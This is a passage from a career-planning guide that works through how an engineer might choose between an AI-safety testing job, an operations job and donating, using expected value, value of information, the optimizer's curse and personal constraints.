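testing: 0.15 × ($200,000 − $40,000) = $24,000 a year

operations: 0.30 × ($150,000 − $40,000) = $33,000 a year

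So if the engineer can pursue only one path, and both take similar effort, it makes sense to try operations first, even though testing is the better job. If the effort differs, it makes sense to divide each path's gain by its hours of preparation. With 30 hours for testing and 60 for operations, testing would gain $800 per hour and operations $550.

An engineer who can apply for both the testing and operations roles should do so. If the two outcomes are independent, applying for both has an expected gain of about $52,000 a year, about $19,000 more than applying for the operations role alone. 80,000 Hours' *How to make tough career decisions* notes that people often agonise over two paths when applying would have made the answer obvious. There is still a 60% chance that neither employer makes an offer, which is a good reason not to resign before receiving one.

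If the evaluator has a strong second candidate, the engineer's edge in testing falls from $200,000 to $50,000. Operations is then the better choice even if both employers make offers. Testing beats staying by only $10,000, and the expected gain from pursuing it falls from $24,000 to $1,500. If the engineer is already applying for operations, a testing application adds only about $1,000 a year. The tests matter as much as before, and the evaluator may be just as keen to hire, but the engineer now has little reason to spend weeks preparing.

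### Which guess could change the ranking?

The engineer doesn't know any of these numbers exactly, so it helps to write a plausible range for each one and work out how far the number would have to move to change the decision. In the last column below, one guess changes at a time while the others stay at their best estimates.

| Guess | Best value | Plausible range | Testing deserves the first effort if it is |
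|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a testing offer | 15% | 5–30% | above 21% |
| Value of testing | $200,000 | $50,000–400,000 | above $260,000 |
| Chance of an operations offer | 30% | 15–50% | below 22% |
| Value of operations | $150,000 | $100,000–200,000 | below $120,000 |
| Donation if the engineer stays | $40,000 | $30,000–50,000 | above $100,000 |

The engineer can stop refining the donation budget, because no plausible figure would change the order. Testing would equal operations if staying were worth $100,000, since it would then improve on staying by twice as much but be half as likely to lead to an offer. Above that figure, testing would lead. Operations has only a weak lead, because any of the other four guesses could reverse the order.

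80,000 Hours' *How to investigate your career uncertainties and make a judgement call* recommends ranking uncertainties by how easily you can resolve them and how much difference the answer would make. The engineer's chance of an offer ranks high on both. Someone who hires for these jobs could look at the engineer's CV for ten minutes and say whether a 15% chance is absurd. The engineer's advantage in testing matters at least as much, but nobody can judge it well until the evaluator has met the other candidates.

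### How much is an answer worth?

In decision analysis, the "value of information" is the benefit you can expect from learning something before you choose. *Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) illustrates it with an umbrella. Carrying one causes 5 points of inconvenience, getting caught in the rain without one causes 50, and the chance of rain is 30%. Without a forecast, it is best to always carry the umbrella, which causes 5 points of inconvenience. With a perfect forecast, you would carry it only on wet days, for an average of 1.5 points. The forecast is therefore worth 3.5 points.

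No real test can be worth more than a perfect one. In an MIT lecture, de Neufville calls the imaginary perfect test a "Cassandra machine" and uses its value as an upper limit. If a test would cost more than that, you can reject it without working out how accurate it is.

Suppose the engineer's edge in testing is equally likely to be $350,000 or $50,000, which still averages $200,000, while operations is worth $150,000. With both offers and no further information, the engineer would take testing. If they knew the true figure for testing, they would take testing in the good case and operations in the bad one, which averages $250,000. Knowing the true figure is therefore worth $50,000 for each year in the job.

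Before the engineer has any offers, the same answer is worth only $6,750 a year, because they may never get to use it. Hard questions about a role are usually best left until you have an offer, unless a phone call would settle them.

Suppose the engineer could take a week of unpaid leave to work alongside the evaluator's team, and would get the right answer 80% of the time. If the engineer already had both offers, the week would be worth $20,000 for each year in the job, far more than the roughly $4,000 in lost pay on a $200,000 salary. Before any offers, it would be worth $2,250 for each year in the job and might not justify the effort.

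Information tends to be worth most when the options look nearly equal, according to a 1982 result that Bickel cites in *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information*. If operations were also worth $200,000, a perfect answer about testing would be worth $75,000 a year instead of $50,000. But if two options look equal and nothing you could feasibly learn would show which is better, you may as well pick either.

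80,000 Hours advises people to stop investigating once their best guess has stopped changing, rather than wait until they feel confident, because some questions will stay open however long people spend on them. Bigger commitments justify more research. Medical school, for example, takes about seven years, so months of research beforehand could easily be worthwhile.

### Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

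Suppose three jobs would do the same amount of good. The engineer's estimate for each is as likely to be too high as too low, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of $50,000. The job that looks best is then the one whose error happens to be most favorable. On average, the engineer will overestimate it by 0.85 standard deviations, or about $42,000. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it arises even if no estimate is biased. The overestimate grows with the number of options. A textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about two standard deviations for 30 equally good options, which here would be $100,000.

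The effect is weaker when one option really is better, because that option can come first without luck, but it doesn't vanish quickly. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, you would pick the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler first printed 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation, which they corrected in 2007.

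The top option may still be the right choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, stresses that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate and not necessarily a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, correcting them doesn't change their order.

Your ranking of the options can change if some estimates are much less certain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charity programmes. Half were speculative, with estimation errors four times as large as the rest, but the two groups were equally good on average. Picking the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative programme 93% of the time, which was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative half saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall.

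Smith and Winkler's remedy is to mix each estimate with what you would have guessed before doing the analysis. For errors and true values that follow bell curves, titotal gives the formula:

corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior guess

w = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

Suppose the engineer expects a typical job of this kind to be worth $80,000 a year more than if the next candidate took it, with true values spread around that by about $60,000. The testing estimate depends on whether companies act on warnings, so its errors might have a spread of $120,000. Operations is easier to judge because the engineer can ask how many hours it would save researchers, so suppose the errors in that estimate have a spread of $30,000. The testing estimate then gets a weight of 0.2 and the operations estimate gets 0.8.

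testing: 0.2 × $200,000 + 0.8 × $80,000 = $104,000

operations: 0.8 × $150,000 + 0.2 × $80,000 = $136,000

After the correction, operations is the better job even with both offers in hand.

The correction depends on the engineer's guesses for the prior and both spreads. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* worried that it might just hide old mistakes in the prior. titotal accepts that correcting can introduce new errors, and that it goes too far when the estimates share a mistake. For example, the engineer might overrate AI safety work in general, which would inflate both figures but barely change how they compare. The engineer should also avoid correcting twice, which is easy to do if they have already marked testing down for being speculative.

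A simpler way to get much of the benefit is to check the leading option harder than the others, because it is the one most likely to have benefited from an undetected mistake. The engineer could ask a friend who knows the field to spend an hour arguing against that option.

A speculative job may still be worth trying. Suppose testing has a 30% chance of being worth $350,000 a year and a 70% chance of being worth $50,000, and one year in the job would reveal which. The average is $140,000 a year, slightly below the $150,000 for operations. Over five years, operations would produce $750,000, while starting in testing and moving to operations if it disappoints would produce $980,000 on average. But if the operations job would be gone after a year, starting in testing would produce only $700,000. So before choosing testing, the engineer should find out how easily they could move to operations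 later. Some moves are hard to reverse. 80,000 Hours gives the example of leaving academia after a PhD, since few people get back in.

### Is this false precision?

According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, people who compare AI safety projects for a living mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants, rather than explicit calculations. They save those for narrower questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will pass. GiveWell has much better data and calls cost-effectiveness the most important input in judging a programme's impact, but it doesn't judge programmes by those estimates alone, as a commenter on the forum version of *The best cause will disappoint you* pointed out. So an engineer has little reason to trust that an option estimated at $33,000 is better than one estimated at $24,000.

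They shouldn't, because the ranges have already shown that a gap of that size means little. It would be sensible to treat any gap smaller than a factor of two as a tie. But titotal points out that ranking options by instinct still relies on an uncertain measure, so the curse still applies, and instinct may add errors of its own. An engineer who just feels that testing is more important may also forget to ask how likely they are to get an offer.

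A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argued that how you use numbers in a decision often matters more than how many you use. That seems right. The engineer's rough figures showed that the strength of the second candidate matters enormously and the donation budget hardly at all, and neither conclusion depends on accurate inputs. The objection would be fair if the engineer had used the same figures to tell a friend that operations is 37.5% better.

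When the sum and your instinct disagree, it's better to find out why before overruling either. 80,000 Hours thinks intuition is fairly good at judging whether you can trust the people you would work with, because you have had years of practice and quick feedback. It is much less reliable about how a job you have never done would affect the world. If the engineer dreads the operations job because the director interrupted everyone in the interview, the sum has left out useful evidence.

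### Money, family and health

Even a valuable job does little good if you have to quit after five months to pay the mortgage. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, which grew out of interviews with senior people in AI assurance, says experienced candidates want at least two years of secure funding, a role that later employers will respect, and reasonable pay. It suggests that employers should expect candidates to take a salary cut of around 50% at most, and notes that nonprofits rarely replace lost bonuses and shares. These are one person's benchmarks, and your own needs may differ depending on your savings and whether you have children to support.

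Setting limits is usually easier than assigning a value to every consideration. The engineer might decide that the household needs $100,000 a year, that they can't move while a parent is ill, and that they won't go without health insurance. They can then compare only the options that satisfy all three. If they are unsure whether a limit is real, they can imagine a job ten times as good that would break it. If they would move for that job, for example, then staying where they live is a strong preference rather than a limit, and they can weigh it against the good the job would do.

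Citizenship can rule out a role, whatever its other merits. If an employer can't sponsor a visa the candidate needs, the candidate can't take the job, so it's worth asking before preparing an application. Someone whose right to stay in a country depends on their job may have only weeks to find another sponsor if the small nonprofit employing them runs out of money. They might do better to transfer to a more stable employer, or wait a year for permanent residence, than to take a role with a better title.

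80,000 Hours recommends dropping or changing any option with a serious risk of burnout, bankruptcy or a ruined reputation, since any of these could stop you from doing good later. It also suggests having a "Plan Z" for the worst case, such as living on savings or taking a temporary job. If your Plan Z would be intolerable, it makes sense to save more before taking the risk. People with dependants who can't live on a nonprofit salary can still do a lot of good by donating.

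### Other moral aims, and doubts about existential risk

Some commitments can't be added into an option's score. The engineer may have promised a colleague to finish a project, or feel a duty to support relatives abroad. A slightly higher score for another option is a poor reason to break a promise.

The engineer may also doubt that existential risk should come first, in which case their $40,000 could go to global health instead. In 2022 Kaufman used a figure of about $5,000 per life saved for charities that GiveWell recommends. At that price, the donation would save about eight people a year.

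By comparison, the virus test described earlier lowered existential risk by an estimated 1 in 56 million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people alive, that is equivalent to preventing nearly 150 deaths on average, in addition to the 25 prevented in lesser epidemics. If the runner-up would have achieved four-fifths as much, the engineer's own contribution is about 35 deaths prevented. On these guesses, the test is the better choice even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. But if the chance of such an epidemic becoming an existential catastrophe were one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand, the engineer's contribution would fall to eight, the same as the donation. Someone who cares only about people alive now could reasonably choose either option, while someone who also counts all the people who would never be born after an extinction will probably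 favour the test by a wide margin.

Philosophers don't agree on how to act when you are unsure which moral view is right. You could weight each view by how likely you think it is, but this requires a common scale for comparing them, and the view with the largest stakes may then determine your choice even if you think it is probably wrong. Or you could divide your efforts. An engineer who is 70% convinced by the case for existential risk might work in AI safety and donate to global health. This achieves less according to the view they find more likely, but many people will find it easier to live with. Money is also easier to divide and redirect than a career, which is why 80,000 Hours thinks earning to give suits people who are very unsure which problems matter most.

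### A one-page procedure

80,000 Hours suggests reviewing a career plan every 6 to 24 months, and sooner while you are learning a lot. The dates below are for someone who starts on Monday 7 December 2026 and keeps their current job while applying.

| Date | What to do |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | Write down the decision, the deadline, and your limits on pay, place, health and conscience. Drop any option that breaks them or seems likely to do harm. |
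| 14 December | List the options that remain. Include staying and donating, and at least one you hadn't considered before. |
| 21 December | For each option, guess the chance of an offer and the yearly good you would do beyond the next candidate. Give a range for both, then calculate the expected gain over staying. |
| 4 January 2027 | Find the guess that could most easily change the order. Ask someone who knows, and spend less on the answer than it could be worth. |
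| 1 February | Start applying, beginning with the largest expected gain for the effort. Write down a Plan B and a Plan Z. |
| When an offer arrives | Ask for two weeks. Find out how good the runner-up is and how long the funding will last. Mark down the most speculative estimates, have a friend argue against your favourite, and compare again. |
| 7 June | If you have no offer, look at the stage where each application failed. Change the applications, or move to Plan B if you have reached the limit you set. |
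| 6 December | If you took a job, compare the year with what you predicted. Stay if it went as well as you expected and nothing clearly better has appeared. Otherwise, return to the first step. |
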